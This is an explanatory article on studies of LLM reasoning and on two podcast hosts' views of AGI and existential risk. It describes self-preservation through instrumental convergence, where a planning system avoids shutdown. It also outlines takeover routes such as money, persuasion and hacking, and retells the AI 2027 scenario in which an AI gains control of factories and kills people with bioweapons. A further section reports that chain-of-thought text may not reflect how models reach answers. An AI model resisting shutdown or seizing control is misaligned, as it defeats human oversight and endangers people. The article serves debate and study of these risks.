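The model may still have combined known techniques from its training text. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably do "approximate retrieval", which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Mathematicians reuse known techniques too. If memorisation includes combining old ideas into a new proof, the word no longer implies that a model will fail on new problems, which was the point of the original criticism. Memorisation no longer fully explains what LLMs do, but a single proof doesn't show how reliably the model solves problems of that kind.

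### Where models still failed

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested models' reliability by describing a set of strings and asking for a finite-state automaton that accepts exactly those strings, like the two-state machine that checks for an even number of 1s. The models scored 84–90% on problems from public sources, but their accuracy fell by 30–64% on unseen problems. Hints helped with shallow mistakes but didn't reliably repair automata whose overall structure was wrong.

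The drop is serious, but the problems' novelty may not be the only cause. The team wrote some of the unseen problems by hand with several interacting constraints, which probably also made them harder. Even if the 64% drop is in percentage points, the models still solved at least about a fifth of the unseen problems, and a model that could only recall old answers shouldn't manage that. The team presented the study in July 2026, so the models it tested were probably already some months old.

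Models scored lower on spatial puzzles. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine models on 900 grid puzzles in which the solver has to keep the whole board consistent, for example by drawing a single closed loop. The models couldn't run code. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting, solved 71% of the easy puzzles, 44% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 60% of the easy puzzles and 9% of the hard ones. The three strongest models solved no loop or symmetry puzzles above the easy level.

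GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were smaller, cheaper models, so these scores don't show what the companies' largest models could do, even at the time. The team also found that the models did better on hard bridge-building puzzles when an external tool kept track of the board and listed the remaining constraints. They concluded that the models had more trouble extracting the constraints from a text grid than reasoning about them, which fits Davis's finding about space. Trouble reading the grid is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence of memorisation, since a program generated the puzzles and recall can't easily explain 71% on the easy ones.

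The best-known negative result of 2025 came from Apple researchers, who tested models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 and eight take 255. According to Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight.

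Random slips don't explain such a sudden collapse. If each move carries the same independent risk of error, a model that completes 127 moves correctly 80% of the time should complete 255 correctly about 64% of the time. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that a training quirk in now-obsolete models caused the failures, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He has an interest in the answer, but anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test.

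### Does the written reasoning show how a model gets its answer?

Several experiments described by Quanta cast doubt on whether a model's chain of thought is an accurate record of how it reached its answer. Researchers could use such a record to judge whether the model reasons in the process sense. In 2025 Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. A model trained only on correct reasoning text still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.

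Another team, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open models on mathematics questions. They found that between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. But many steps did matter, and Maniparambil and colleagues tested which mistakes do harm by inserting them into partial solutions to TopoBench puzzles and asking a model to continue. Committing too early to a wrong path, or breaking a rule, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on two types of puzzle, while repeating earlier reasoning did no measurable harm.

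So the text can affect the answer without being a faithful account of how the model found it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose study found reasoning models using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" on visual puzzles, told Quanta that to trust these systems, people need them to get the right answers for the right reasons. Bubeck thought it more productive to ask what the models can do. Better test scores alone won't show whether a model reached its answers for the right reasons.

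The unit distance proof shows the difficulty. Bubeck said that the model had reasoned as a human would, without a proof-checking program, and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can check the proof, but they can't use the summary to check how the model found it.

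## What did the hosts say about AGI and its dangers?

Scarfe and Duggar both doubted that language models reason, but they seem to have disagreed about how dangerous AI could become. In 2023 Scarfe dismissed warnings of extinction as mostly speculation. In 2024 Duggar appeared on a podcast that advertised him as having a high P(doom), or estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

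### Scarfe on the Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers met in Toronto to debate the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, argued for it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Ten days later, Machine Learning Street Talk released a two-hour commentary by Scarfe and David Foster, who had written a textbook on generative deep learning. Its notes list only these two, so the commentary is not evidence of Duggar's opinion.

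Scarfe and Foster found the arguments on both sides largely speculative. They disagreed most strongly with Tegmark, who had said AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", meaning its harm could reach as far as human extinction. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, they objected that he gave no credible mechanism for this and relied more on imagined future technology than on present abilities and trends. Bengio had argued that machines would necessarily come to want to preserve themselves. Scarfe and Foster replied that nobody had evidence of current systems developing desires, let alone dangerous ones.

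They also criticised LeCun, although they agreed with him that AI was still far from human level. They thought he should have explained what current systems couldn't do and why nobody needed to fear superintelligence in the near future. Scarfe said that without such details the discussion had descended into "philosophy", the only argument in the notes attributed to him alone. The hosts were most favourable to Mitchell, and strongly agreed with her that existing AI gave no support to scenarios of malevolent or misguided superintelligence. The notes describe claims of an impending threat as overblown and harmful to progress.

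In their commentary, Scarfe and Foster concluded that no speaker had made a credible case that "today's AI" posed an existential threat. But the motion was about research and development, and so about what people might build next. Someone could accept everything Scarfe and Foster said about the models of 2023 and still vote for the motion.

Their demand for a mechanism is harder to dismiss, but Scarfe had already heard a reply to it from Connor Leahy, in an interview recorded in December 2022 and released the following April. Leahy described what he called "futuristic whack-a-mole", in which a futurist describes one way that AGI could cause a disaster, someone else proposes a fix, and they start again with another scenario. Leahy worried that a system smarter than people could find routes to disaster that neither of them had thought of. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a strong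 program can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him.

But the chess player's confidence is based on a long record of games, and no such record exists for AI takeovers. So the lack of a mechanism is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker reason to treat the risk as negligible. According to the notes, governments should also have "extraordinary evidence" before they restrict research. That standard protects useful work from vague fears, but if the harm is extinction, the evidence might come too late.

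The objection to Bengio works best against the word "necessarily". A weaker version of his argument doesn't need machines to have anything like a survival instinct. A program that can plan and has the goal of keeping a factory running has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the factory would stop. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Whether a real system would act on that reason depends on how people train it and what they let it control.

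### Did Scarfe think AGI was possible?

The notes to the Munk commentary are critical, but they include a concession that the question is "how and when" machines might surpass human intelligence, not whether they eventually will. If Scarfe shared Foster's view, he was sceptical about how and when this would happen but accepted that it would. The notes give no date, but they list a body, emotions and common-sense reasoning as what was missing for human-level AI.

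Later that year Scarfe interviewed Lancelot Da Costa, a mathematician working on theories of the brain, and one four-minute chapter is titled "Intelligence is specialised". The usual argument for this is that no method works well on every possible problem, because the assumptions that help a learner with some problems hurt it on others. Da Costa wanted to give machines some of the "core knowledge" that people seem to start with, so that the machines would learn from fewer examples. The notes don't show which man made the claim in the chapter title, or whether Scarfe accepted it.

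Even if the claim is true, it doesn't rule out AGI in the usual sense. Human intelligence would be specialised too, and an AGI needs to handle only the range of tasks that people handle. A specialised system could also be dangerous, since one that was good only at breaking into computers could do a lot of damage.

The next chapter of the same interview is a six-minute section called "The magic of agents". A week earlier, the show's notes for a conversation between Stephen Wolfram and Karl Friston included the question of whether a rock or an "AI catflap" could have agency. That question is about what an agent is, and doesn't show whether Scarfe thought LLMs lacked agency.

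Scarfe's choice of guests doesn't show what his own position is, because the show invited people with opposite views. In December 2020 all three regular panelists talked to Eray Özkural, an AGI researcher who accused Tegmark and others of neo-Luddism and of capturing research budgets with "doomsday fear-mongering". In August 2024 Pedro Domingos argued for developing AI faster. In June 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk released *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, who both warn of catastrophe, alongside Gary Marcus. The title isn't evidence that Scarfe had come to believe AGI was close, although it sounds like a forecast that it is.

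### Duggar's P(doom)

Shapira released his debate with Duggar on 8 October 2024 under the title "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?!" and promised that the answer "might shock you". They discussed Duggar's P(doom) for eleven minutes near the start. The notes from Doom Debates don't include the figure, the period it covered or the causes Duggar considered. Shapira wanted people to watch and put a question mark in the title, so "high" is only a rough hint until someone checks the recording.

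An estimate of the risk depends heavily on the period it covers. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a year would put it at about 10% over ten years and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) over a hundred. The estimate also depends on which causes it includes. One that includes people using AI to start a nuclear war will be higher than one that covers only machines seizing power.

Duggar and Shapira spent about an hour on risk in the second half. They began with ten minutes on "The 100-Year View", which suggests but doesn't prove that Duggar's figure covered a long period. The notes list the topics without Duggar's answers, so the text below gives the argument on each topic, and his own position still needs to be checked.

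Duggar and Shapira discussed whether intelligence is enough to take over. The argument that it is enough is that a clever enough system could make money, persuade people and break into computers, and so acquire whatever else it needed. A chapter on "The Hackable Universe" presumably covered the idea that the world is full of weaknesses to exploit. The argument against is that plans need materials, labour and experiments that take time, and people would resist. The two had just spent five minutes on the difference between intelligence and "optimization power", roughly the ability to steer events towards a chosen outcome, which even a brilliant prisoner may have very little of.

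They also asked whether people could build only narrow AI, meaning separate systems for particular jobs. A program that only predicts the weather is unlikely to plan a takeover. But companies can sell a general system to many more customers, so the proposal works only if all the leading developers refrain from building one. It also does little about misuse, since a narrow program for designing molecules could help someone design a poison.

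The longest chapter of the debate, nearly twenty-four minutes, was on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This was probably where they disagreed most. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent machine could pursue a worthless or cruel goal. Greater intelligence would bring some safety if the thesis is false because very intelligent systems tend to discover what is right and act on it.

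However, the thesis is about what is possible, and a high P(doom) also requires a claim about what is likely. Some people argue that a machine will probably end up with a goal that is bad for humanity because there are many more bad goals than good ones. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI criticised these counting arguments on Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. They depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another. But training favours some outcomes over others, so the dispute has to be about which ones it favours.

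Near the end, Duggar and Shapira discussed "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a 2018 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, people want to send a rocket to the moon before anyone has worked out the mathematics of orbits. Yudkowsky argued that researchers still lacked the basic theory for giving AI the right goals, and that more careful engineering couldn't replace that theory.

Three days after the Shapira debate came out, Duggar and Scarfe discussed AI harm and existential risk for four minutes in their own episode, then moved on to AI ethics and practical policy. In the notes, Machine Learning Street Talk called the debate "must watch" but didn't give either host's position on the risk.

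### Doubting LLMs and fearing AI

Duggar could consistently hold that LLMs can't reason and still worry that AI will destroy humanity. His argument about computation applied to a particular kind of model, and P(doom) covers everything that people might build during the period in question. Suppose that someone sees no chance of a catastrophe from LLMs, but a 50% chance that a more capable design will arrive this century and a 40% chance that it will then lead to disaster. That person's P(doom) for the century is 20%, and a proof that LLMs had permanent limits wouldn't change it.

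Duggar's argument doesn't rule out such a design, since it doesn't apply to a model with an external memory. People who think the missing ability can be added have less reason to be reassured that current models lack it.

Misuse doesn't require a machine that reasons either. A fraudster can supply the plan and use an LLM to write thousands of convincing messages. If someone puts an unreliable model in charge of a power grid or a weapon, its failure to reason can also cause harm by accident.

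Nothing in the notes suggests that Duggar said both that LLMs will never be able to plan and that LLMs alone will soon outwit everyone, which would be inconsistent.

### Which of these claims can events test?

The hosts made forecasts about AGI, judgements about the AI of the day, and conceptual claims about what intelligence is or requires. Events can count for or against the forecasts and judgements if they are worded precisely enough, but can't settle the conceptual claims, because people can keep their definitions whatever machines do.

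| Claim | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had shown that the AI of 2023 posed an existential threat (Scarfe and Foster) | Judgement about the present | Held up |
| Language models "remain narrow in scope" (Scarfe and Foster) | Judgement about the present | Overtaken |
| Machines will eventually surpass human intelligence (notes to the Munk commentary) | Forecast with no date | Too vague to test |
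| A high P(doom) (Duggar, according to Shapira's title) | Forecast with no figure or date | Too vague to test |
| Human-level AI needs a body and emotions (notes to the Munk commentary) | Conceptual | None |
| Intelligence is specialised (Da Costa interview, speaker unclear) | Conceptual | None |

The first claim held up partly because it was modest. Tegmark and Bengio were mainly worried about later systems. Calling AI "narrow" was already doubtful in mid-2023, when GPT-4 could write programs, translate and answer questions in law and medicine, and later results in mathematics and programming have made it untenable. Models without bodies achieved those results, which shows that a great deal of intellectual work can be done without a body, though it doesn't refute the view that human-level AI must by definition have one.

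Duggar's P(doom) would be hard to score even if he had given a number. If he had said 30% over a century, he would probably still have expected two years to pass without a catastrophe. Knowing what he thought would happen first would be more useful, because early steps can be checked.

There is no record of either host changing his position on risk between 2023 and 2025. Scarfe judged the risk "overblown" in July 2023, and Duggar was described as having a "high P(doom)" in October 2024. These remarks concern different hosts, so they don't show a change in the show's position.

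Others have been more specific. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. This forecast doesn't refute anything Scarfe or Duggar said, because its main dates are still ahead. If it comes true, events will have answered the "how and when" of the Munk commentary within about five years.

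Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a different view the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Like Scarfe and Foster, they don't assume that a more capable machine will automatically transform the world. Unlike those two, they don't base their argument mainly on what current machines can't do, so the next model is less likely to weaken it. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

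*AI 2027* also describes the kind of mechanism Scarfe and Foster wanted from Tegmark. A leading company uses AI to automate AI research, which speeds up progress. In one of the scenario's two endings, the resulting system wins people's trust, gains control of robots and factories, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. People can check the first step by measuring how much research AI already does. The later steps are a story about systems that don't exist yet, the kind of story Scarfe and Foster called speculation.
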